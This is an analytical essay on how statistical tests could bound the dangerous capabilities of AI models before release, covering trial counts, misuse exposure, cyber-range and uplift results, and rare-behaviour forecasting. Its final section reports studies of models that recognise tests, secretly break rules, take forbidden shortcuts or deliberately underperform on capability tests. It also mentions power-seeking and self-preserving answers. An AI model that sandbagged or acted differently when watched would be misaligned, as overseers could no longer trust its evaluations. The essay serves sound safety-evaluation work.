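This result doesn't prove that the models gave no dangerous help. The trial's default assumption was that AI doesn't help, and the researchers needed strong evidence to reject it. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, but completions were so rare that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

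A company that could pass by finding "no significant difference" would benefit from running a poor study. In a trial with five people in each group, the difference between three successes with AI and none without it would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the company could release the model.

Like the nuclear criterion, the draft criterion reverses the default, so the model fails unless the company shows that the model's help is within the allowed limit. A small study now hurts the company because it will give a high upper limit for that help.

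Suppose the rule forbids a model that doubles the completion rate. In the novice trial, the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit would be about 2.2, by a rough calculation. That is above 2, so the models fail the test even though the AI group did slightly worse.

The researchers also combined all five laboratory tasks in a Bayesian model to get a more precise estimate. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, and the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.) This estimate can't exclude a doubling either. If its uncertainty is roughly log-normal, there is about a 13 percent chance that AI more than doubled the success rate on such a task.

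Hong and colleagues describe 2.6 as the upper bound, which is the right kind of statement. A regulator willing to tolerate a threefold increase could use it with some caution. The researchers added the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but the draft criterion would require them to choose it in advance.

Failing the test would show that the company needed more evidence, not that the models had doubled the success rate. At such low completion rates, the company would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of excluding a doubling if AI has no effect.

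The trial does establish a bound of the simpler kind. Four of 77 people completed the sequence, which gives 95 percent confidence that at most 11.5 percent of similar people with the same help would complete it. But that figure includes people who would have succeeded with the internet alone, so it doesn't measure how much the AI contributed.

Any bound a regulator takes from the trial applies only to the models and users in it. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which newer models have since replaced. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. The trial may fairly represent novices in 2025, but Hong and colleagues caution that it may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which would require stronger elicitation.

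Their method of assigning people to groups is worth copying. An independent statistician used random numbers that NIST publishes, taken at times the researchers had registered beforehand. A company that drew its test networks this way couldn't try fifty seeds and keep the most favourable one.

### Choosing coverage from exposure

Nuclear regulators tolerate a 5 percent chance of exceeding a safety limit partly because the accident is rare and other barriers can still contain radioactive material if the cladding fails. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI company's test, where each trial represents an attempt at misuse and people may make thousands of attempts. If 1,000 amateurs try to break into a network, a success rate of 5 percent means about 50 intrusions.

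Pál and Makai note that in safety analysis, fairly often only a small fraction of reasonable inputs lead to a hazard. Similarly, a language model could fail against nearly every network but succeed against one unusual configuration. Such a model would usually pass a test with 95 percent coverage.

It makes more sense to work backwards from the harm:

Highest acceptable success rate = tolerable expected successes / expected attempts

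If 1,000 attempts are expected and the tolerable expected number of successes is 0.1, the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000 and the coverage is 99.99 percent. If the attempts are independent, 0.1 expected successes means about a 10 percent chance of at least one. The table shows how much the coverage depends on the two inputs.

| Expected attempts | Tolerable expected successes | Highest acceptable rate | Coverage |
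|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 95 percent |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 in 200 | 99.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99 percent |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 99.9999 percent |

So 95 percent would be appropriate if a company expected twenty attempts and could accept one success, which might be true for pranks but not for attacks on hospitals.

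Engineers who put machine learning into safety equipment already set stricter reliability targets for decisions that the system makes more often. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (2020) derives an acceptable probability of failure from the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and the rate at which the system has to operate. If the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours and the component makes 100 decisions an hour, at most 1 decision in 100 million may be dangerous.

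The number of misuse attempts is much harder to estimate than the number of decisions a sensor makes. Under the Code, companies should consider the number of users and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors when identifying risks, but the Code contains no method for turning these into a count of attempts. A company should probably use a high estimate that covers the whole time people will have access to the model. If anyone can download the model, that time has no end, because the company can't recall the copies.

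An attempt in this calculation must also be the same unit as a trial in the test. If the 1,000 expected attempts are 40-hour projects, the evaluator can't use a success rate measured on single five-minute conversations.

When people can already do the dangerous task without AI, the relevant measure is the number of extra successes with AI. In the novice trial, the completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but by a rough calculation, an increase of up to about 5 points can't be ruled out at 95 percent confidence. A 5-point increase would mean about 50 extra completions among 1,000 similar novices. A limit on the ratio of success rates, such as a rule against doubling, also needs a baseline rate, because the same ratio can produce very different numbers of extra successes. Doubling a rate of 6.6 percent adds 66 successes per 1,000 people, while doubling a rate of 1 in 100,000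 adds 0.01.

Safeguards can reduce the exposure. If a filter stops 90 percent of the 1,000 attempts, only 100 reach the model, and a success rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes acceptable. The company has to show that the filter stops 90 percent of attempts, including those by people who rephrase the request and try again. It also has to test the model without the filter, or it will count the filter's benefit twice.

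Confidence is a separate choice from coverage, and 95 percent is a reasonable starting point for a single test. A regulator who expects to review dozens of models, each tested for several dangerous capabilities, may prefer 99 percent. As with code runs, raising confidence to that level adds far fewer trials than raising coverage does.

### Objections to a numerical criterion

The most practical objection is that nobody could run the test. As with a reactor's failure probability, showing that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is met takes about 30,000 trials without a success. At 40 hours each, the invented company would need 1.2 million person-hours, or about 600 working years. Even harmless models would fail, and companies would have a strong incentive to redefine a trial as something shorter and easier.

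A numerical criterion can also distort the choice of test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading favours abilities that a machine can score easily over the ones evaluators care about. Requiring thousands of trials would add to this bias. This is one reason the draft has an independent body, not the company, choose the tasks.

The acceptable rate also depends on guesses about exposure. If the company expects 1,000 attempts and there are 10,000, the rate should have been ten times lower, and the 99.99 percent figure was wrong. A verbal rating of "moderate" doesn't claim such accuracy, but it also depends on some view of how many people will try and how often they will succeed. Writing down 1,000 and 0.1 lets critics dispute those assumptions.

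A deeper problem is that attackers, unlike cladding tubes, learn from one another. If one amateur posts working instructions online, later attempts will succeed far more often than those in the trials did, and a bound on the success rate calculated beforehand won't cover them. The company would have to add those instructions to the elicitation and test again, however many trials it had already run.

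These objections are good reasons not to rest the whole case for release on a single number, but weaker reasons to skip the calculation. Suppose the company can run only 59 trials and the model fails in all of them. The company has then shown that the success rate is at most about 5 percent, which allows for 50 successes in 1,000 attempts when the tolerable number is 0.1. Safeguards, monitoring and limits on access would have to reduce the number of successes by a factor of 500, and the company can be asked for evidence that they do.

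## Calculating how many AI trials the criterion needs

The zero-failure test applies directly to AI trials that either succeed or fail. The formula is the same as for code runs. If p is the highest acceptable success rate, the number of independent trials n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 5 percent.

| Highest acceptable success rate | Trials, no success allowed | Trials, one success allowed |
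|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

For low rates, the number of trials needed when no successes are allowed is about 3 divided by the rate. As with code runs, allowing one success requires more trials but fails fewer good models.

### Reading published results

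Solving the same formula for the success rate shows what a published result rules out. After n failures in n trials, the highest success rate not ruled out at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten trials that is 26 percent, since a model with that success rate would fail all ten about 5 percent of the time. If some trials succeed, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit gives the corresponding figure.

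The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The upper limit on its success rate is 61 percent and the lower limit is about 9 percent, each at 95 percent confidence.

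Those ten attempts show that the model does not meet a criterion that tolerates 1 success in 10,000, because a model that met it would almost never succeed three times in ten. A few trials can show that a model has a capability, but it takes thousands to show that successes are that rare. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so 29,956 attempts could use about 3 trillion tokens.

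The model did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI's account doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate which success rates the failure rules out. If there were ten, the success rate could still have been as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A bound from the April tests would not have applied to the newer version.

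With six successes in ten trials, the true success rate could be as high as 85 percent. The improvement from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two models that both succeed about half the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result and the number of steps completed may be stronger evidence.

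METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take an expert eight hours or more. At 95 percent confidence, a model that failed all 31 could still have a success rate of up to 9 percent on tasks of that kind. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. An evaluator who trusted only the measured tasks would have five trials, and a model that failed all five could still have a success rate of up to 45 percent.

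Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number from 14 to 31, the upper confidence limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It also says that METR doesn't publish the task length at which a model succeeds 99 percent of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Testing for a 1 percent chance of success is difficult for the same reasons.

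### Repeated attempts at the same task

METR normally runs each task six times, but six runs of one task give an evaluator less information than single runs of six different tasks. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent trial with a 50 percent chance of success, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

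Statisticians describe this pattern with a within-task correlation. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if every attempt at a task has the same result. With m attempts at each task and a correlation of ρ, a common approximation is:

Equivalent independent trials = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 12 tasks with five attempts at each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. The 60 attempts give about as much information as 60 / 3, or 20, independent trials. If the model never succeeds, the upper bound on its success rate is about 14 percent, nearly three times the bound for 60 independent trials.

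| Within-task correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Bound after 60 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9 percent |
| 0.2 | 33 | 8.6 percent |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 percent |
| 0.8 | 14 | 19 percent |
| 1 | 12 | 22 percent |

These bounds are approximate, except in the first and last rows. The formula is correct for the variance of an estimated success rate, but the chance of seeing no successes also depends on how difficulty varies between tasks. For a correlation of 0.5, the least favourable pattern of difficulty gives a bound of about 13 percent, and a common model of varying success rates (the beta distribution) gives about 11 percent, so the approximation is slightly cautious in this example.

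A bigger problem is that 60 failures provide no information about the correlation. When every outcome is the same, the evaluator can't tell whether attempts at one task resemble each other more than attempts at different tasks do. The correlation has to come from earlier results or an assumption. For the GPT-5 agent it was roughly two-thirds, if the tasks with mixed results succeeded about half the time. It could be very different for a set of dangerous tasks that are nearly all too hard. An evaluator without good evidence about the correlation should count the 12 tasks as 12 trials and report the 22 percent bound, which holds for any correlation.

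Extra attempts at the same task also soon add little information. If those attempts have a correlation of 0.5, then 12 tasks can never count as more than 24 independent trials, however many times each is attempted. AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones all used one simulated network, so they support a statement about that network. The draft criterion concerns a wide population of networks, and under it the ten attempts would count as fewer than two independent trials at the same correlation.

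Tasks can be related as well. If someone builds twelve networks from three templates, a model that can't attack one network may fail against every other network from the same template. METR allows for this by recalculating its results on random resamples of task families, tasks and runs. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses the issue at the planning stage by using earlier results to work out an evaluation's precision. An evaluator planning a zero-failure test should also set a minimum number of sources, or the company could reach 299 tasks by making small changes to ten.

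### Error bars when successes are rare

Evaluators commonly calculate error bars using the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For an observed success rate r in n trials, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). If the model never succeeds, r and the standard error are both 0, so the error bar has no width, whether the model failed ten times or ten thousand. Resampling has the same defect, because every resample from a set of failures contains only failures.

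*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a 20-question benchmark in which a model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. If a model got one of the 20 right, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about −5 to 15 percent, while the Clopper-Pearson interval would run from 0.1 to 25 percent.

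A few hundred trials may also be too few when successes are rare. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, even 3,000 trials give only three successes on average, and the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. The exact binomial calculation works for any number of trials, as long as they are independent.

Clustered standard errors relax the assumption that questions are independent. The evaluator groups related questions and calculates the standard error from how much the results vary between groups. Economists use the method widely, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) draws on their work to analyze language model evaluations. The method suits benchmarks with many successes and failures, but it gives an error of zero when there are no successes.

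Hierarchical models give each task its own success rate and estimate how those rates vary between tasks. They can include several levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. AISI has published a Bayesian framework of this kind because it found that conventional methods don't account for uncertainty at every level and can make AI models look more or less capable than they are.

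NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses similar statistical models to separate accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on a wider population of questions. It also estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. An evaluator could use that breakdown to find the within-task correlation needed to plan a test. If the model being tested never succeeds, though, the result depends heavily on the prior chosen for task difficulty.

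Two other proposals are meant for everyday evaluations. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals and suggests adding trials until the interval narrows to a width the evaluator chose in advance. That works well for comparing models. But in a pass-or-fail test, a company that kept adding trials until its model passed would exceed the permitted 5 percent risk, just as a nuclear company would if it kept adding code runs until it passed.

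*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for small evaluations, including those where one language model grades another's answers. The tool corrects for the grader's errors when calculating intervals, because statistics on uncorrected grades can be misleading.

This work makes the uncertainty in a result clearer, and some of it would change the bound a company could claim. The company would still need thousands of trials when the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000.

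### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

Some researchers try to avoid the large trial counts by measuring how close a model comes to a dangerous output. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query it refuses a hundred times may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Like a calculated cladding temperature, it has a value even when no failure occurs.

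The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability, fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale, and extends the line to rarer queries. A straight line on that scale means that the logarithm of the probability shrinks toward zero by a fixed proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The top 1 percent have an elicitation probability (the chance of drawing out the dangerous answer) of at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which are chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A model that looked safe in the test could therefore give the dangerous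 answer about once in every 60 attempts at the worst query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific sentence, which they could calculate from the model's internal probabilities without repeated sampling.

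| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the highest values | Average error, log-normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the simpler alternative of fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries, which gives too little weight to the extremes. Its average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, is still large for a safety case. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. However, the probabilities were often tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

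Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to real misuse. They sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per query, and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average absolute error of 0.17. About three-quarters of the forecasts were correct on whether that probability would exceed 50 percent.

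In another experiment, the queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role. The researchers asked whether any of these prompts would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, but this rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the undesirable answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

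The direction of the error matters most for the draft criterion. In the main test, the forecast of the highest probability was too low 34 percent of the time, so a company that used it as an upper bound would have about 66 percent confidence, far short of 95. The company could add a margin large enough to cover 95 percent of past errors, but it would have to show that those errors came from comparable forecasts. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

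*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related approach. It estimates each test query's chance of producing a harmful output, then calculates how likely a larger set is to include a query whose chance is above some threshold. If a share s of queries is above the threshold, the probability that n new queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at 0.1 percent and 1,000 queries, this probability is 63 percent.

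The experiment used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, 7,725 in all, with 30 percent for evaluation and 70 percent to represent deployment. If paraphrases of the same query ended up in both groups, the forecast was easier than it would be for new queries. This is the clustering problem again, and an evaluator could avoid it by keeping all the paraphrases of a query in the same group.

Both methods are best suited to short exchanges. To estimate the elicitation probability for one simulated network, an evaluator would have to repeat a long attack many times, and several hundred times if the probability were 1 in 100. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, and have been checked only up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

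### The older result on software reliability

Aircraft engineers had to do the same calculation when software began to control critical equipment. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

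They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement as programmers fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six fixes. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures suggested that 23 fixes would be enough. But the last bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

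Whether enough trials can be run depends on how long each one takes. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. Some AI evaluations might, because a company can send a model millions of short questions and grade the answers automatically. Running enough trials of a 40-hour intrusion is still infeasible.

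Their warning about extrapolation also applies to AI forecasts. Experiments at moderate failure rates can disprove a model of rare failures, but they can't confirm it for failures too rare to observe. Jones and colleagues' tests support forecasts up to the sizes they checked, but their suggestion that the method would extend to billions of queries, though plausible, is untested.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If engineers have no useful prior information and a program runs for some period without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. The same holds almost exactly for AI trials with a uniform prior. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 1,000 trials, the chance that it will also fail in all of the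 next 1,000 is about 50 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 9,000 initial trials, all of them failures.

That is fewer than the 29,956 trials in the table because the Bayesian figure is based on an average over all the success rates that are still possible, while the draft criterion requires 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### What earlier evidence can add

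To replace most of the trials with other evidence, a company would need strong evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong it would have to be. In one example, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running another million hours without one. They would have had to put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

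A good track record adds less than it may seem. If a development method has produced n acceptable products out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight harmless models, the expected chance that the ninth will be harmless is 90 percent. This assumes that the ninth resembles the others, but companies usually release new models because they can do more. For example, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower about a month after AISI had reported that no version could.

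Earlier evidence can still help a lot when it is strong and there are some trials to check it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating an expert's doubt about a claim formally in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an expert is 95 percent sure that a model's success rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The expert hasn't said what the rate would be if this claim is wrong, so a cautious regulator might assume that the model would then always succeed. The average success rate across both possibilities is about 5 percent.

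Suppose the model fails 59 independent trials. The failures rule out a model that always succeeds, and the worst remaining possibility is a success rate low enough to produce no successes in 59 trials. By a worst-case calculation, the average success rate is now at most about 1 in 2,400, or about 1 in 210 if the expert was only 50 percent sure at the start. With 1,000 expected attempts, even a rate of 1 in 2,400 would mean up to about 0.4 successes, four times the tolerable number in the draft example.

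The expert's 95 percent would need its own justification, which might come from cheap tests of the individual steps in an attack. A model that can't do any of the steps is unlikely to complete the attack. Failing at only one step is weaker evidence, because the model might find a way around that step.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that nobody has to prove such extreme reliability. They cited British nuclear guidance under which analysts could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times a plant called on it. Any further protection had to come from separate equipment. In the later *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set a universal numerical limit of their own. They wrote that faster computers had made far more testing possible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the method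 of recognising failures then became more important.

An AI regulator could also cap the success rate a company may claim from trials and require safeguards to provide the rest. The company would then have to show how well the safeguards work in combination. In the earlier example, safeguards had to reduce successful attacks by a factor of 500. If a filter misses 1 attempt in 20 and account monitoring misses 1 in 25, together they miss 1 in 500 only if their misses are independent.

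Software engineers once made the same assumption of independence about programs written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. AI safeguards may also fail together, because an attacker who knows how to disguise a request from a filter may also know how to hide it from account monitoring. Testing the safeguards separately would take 59 attempts on one and 74 on the other, with no misses. Testing the pair directly, without assuming independence, would take 1,497 attempts with none getting past both.

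## Checking whether AI trials support the calculation

The trial counts above are valid only if each trial measures what a real attacker could get from the model. If every trial limits the model's performance in the same way, running more trials won't correct the result, just as running a code more times doesn't remove an error shared by every run. The table lists the assumptions an evaluator has to make, the evidence that would support each one, and how nuclear analysts deal with a similar weakness.

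| Assumption | Supporting evidence | Nuclear remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation is at least as good as an attacker's | Success stops rising when the evaluator adds tools, tuning or computing | Pessimistic inputs and added allowances |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Results from similar tests and real use agree | Comparison of the code with experiments |
| The scoring counts the right outcomes | Rules fixed in advance and a check of doubtful trials | Limits and crash rules fixed in advance |
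| Test users search as hard as attackers | Trials in which users can learn from failure | A search for the worst break |
| People use the system that the evaluator tested | A record of every later change, with new tests | Frozen code and reports of changes |
| The company reports every trial | A complete log that outsiders can inspect | Review by the regulator |

### Weak elicitation

Nuclear analysts who are unsure of an input can usually err on the side of safety by choosing a value that raises the calculated temperature. Most shortcuts in AI tests, such as poor tools, short time limits and hasty instructions, instead make a model look less capable, so an upper bound on its capability may be too low.

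The token budget, which limits how much text a model can process in one attempt, has a large effect on results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on short hacking tasks. With the larger budget, the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours of skilled human work.

No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 20 million, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview would presumably have failed all ten attempts instead of succeeding in six. The upper limit on its success rate would have been 26 percent. That figure would be valid for attempts with 20 million tokens, but not for an attacker who can pay for 100 million.

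One remedy is to add a margin to the measured result. If U(S) is the bound on a score, M the margin and L the limit, the model passes when U(S) + M < L. To choose M, the evaluator needs to know how much the score would rise with better elicitation.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports how larger budgets affected the performance of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming that the number after each ± is the standard deviation among the six models and that gains are normally distributed.

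| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | 95/95 limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 50 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
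| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 2 |

In the earlier example, the highest score in 59 trials was 45 and the limit was 60. Adding the average FrontierMath gain brings the score to 57, so the model passes. But some models gain far more than the average, and a margin that allows for this at the 95/95 level brings the score to 97, so the model fails. A margin taken from SWE-Bench Pro would hardly change the result. Nobody knows which benchmark, if any, resembles the dangerous task.

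The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. The table shows only small gains on these tasks because the usual budgets for them were already large. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

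Larger budgets are only one kind of elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecast in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. It also notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) for two models, but did less tuning for the others. For this reason, METR treats its measured time horizons as lower bounds.

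For tests that count successes, a margin would have to multiply the success rate. No multiplier can correct a measured rate of zero, and on The Last Ones, a larger budget can raise a model's success rate from zero to six in ten. The evaluator then has to improve the elicitation until the success rate stops rising, instead of applying a margin.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. It hasn't reached that point on its own hacking exercises, as McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. To track progress over time, AISI has deliberately used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, because newer models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons. The cap is sensible for comparing models, but results obtained under it are a poor bound on what an attacker could do.

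Developers have started to tie elicitation to attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that the resources spent on elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. The company lists fine-tuning (further training on the task), several models working together, and better tools. The reviewers scored this part of the framework at 75 percent and wanted the company to say what resources it assumed attackers had.

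The 1988 reactor demonstration used comparisons with experiments to help set the size of its allowances. A limited search found no AI evaluator that adds a margin tested in a similar way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) comes closest. It calibrates evaluation methods on eight models from one half-year and checks them on eight from the next. The models range from weak to strong, so a method that always gives high estimates would do badly.

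In the same way, a company could develop a margin using one generation of models and test it on the next. The test would show whether the margin covered the capabilities evaluators later elicited, though attackers might still elicit more.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may act differently when a task looks like a test, whereas a reactor code calculates the same temperature whether or not anyone will compare it with an experiment. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

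Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes work with OpenAI on whether models secretly break rules. The researchers measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. The rate rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent between an early and a late version from an experimental OpenAI training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the rise was a side effect. In separate experiments with OpenAI's o3, reasoning about being evaluated made the model less likely to break rules secretly.

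Later results suggest that the problem is growing. In March 2026, Apollo Research reported that this kind of reasoning had also increased during capabilities training in models newer than o3. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best commercial models performed well above chance. The four open-source models ranked a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 80 percent of the time.

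Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how the model's behaviour changed as a result. An evaluator would need to know the size and direction of that change to correct a bound.

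The direction of the effect varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment and calls it very tentative. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts from 34 to 7 percent, but hardly changed the rate for the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

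OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a study published in November 2026. Its researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real programming work. The models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

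The purpose a model attributed to the test seems to have mattered more than whether the model recognized that it was being tested. Models respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly identified the purpose, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they identified it as resisting malicious instructions.

All these studies measured how models choose to behave, but the draft criterion concerns what a model can do. Awareness matters for the criterion if a model performs below its ability. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers this possible on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or on the model's own initiative.

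Suppose a model fails all 59 trials, which puts its success rate in the test at no more than about 5 percent. If it held back in a fifth of the trials, its success rate when trying could be as high as about 6 percent, and if it held back in nine-tenths of them, about 50 percent. If it held back in all of them, the trials provide no bound. The published awareness figures don't show how often a model held back, because a model can recognise a test and still try its best, or recognise it without mentioning it.

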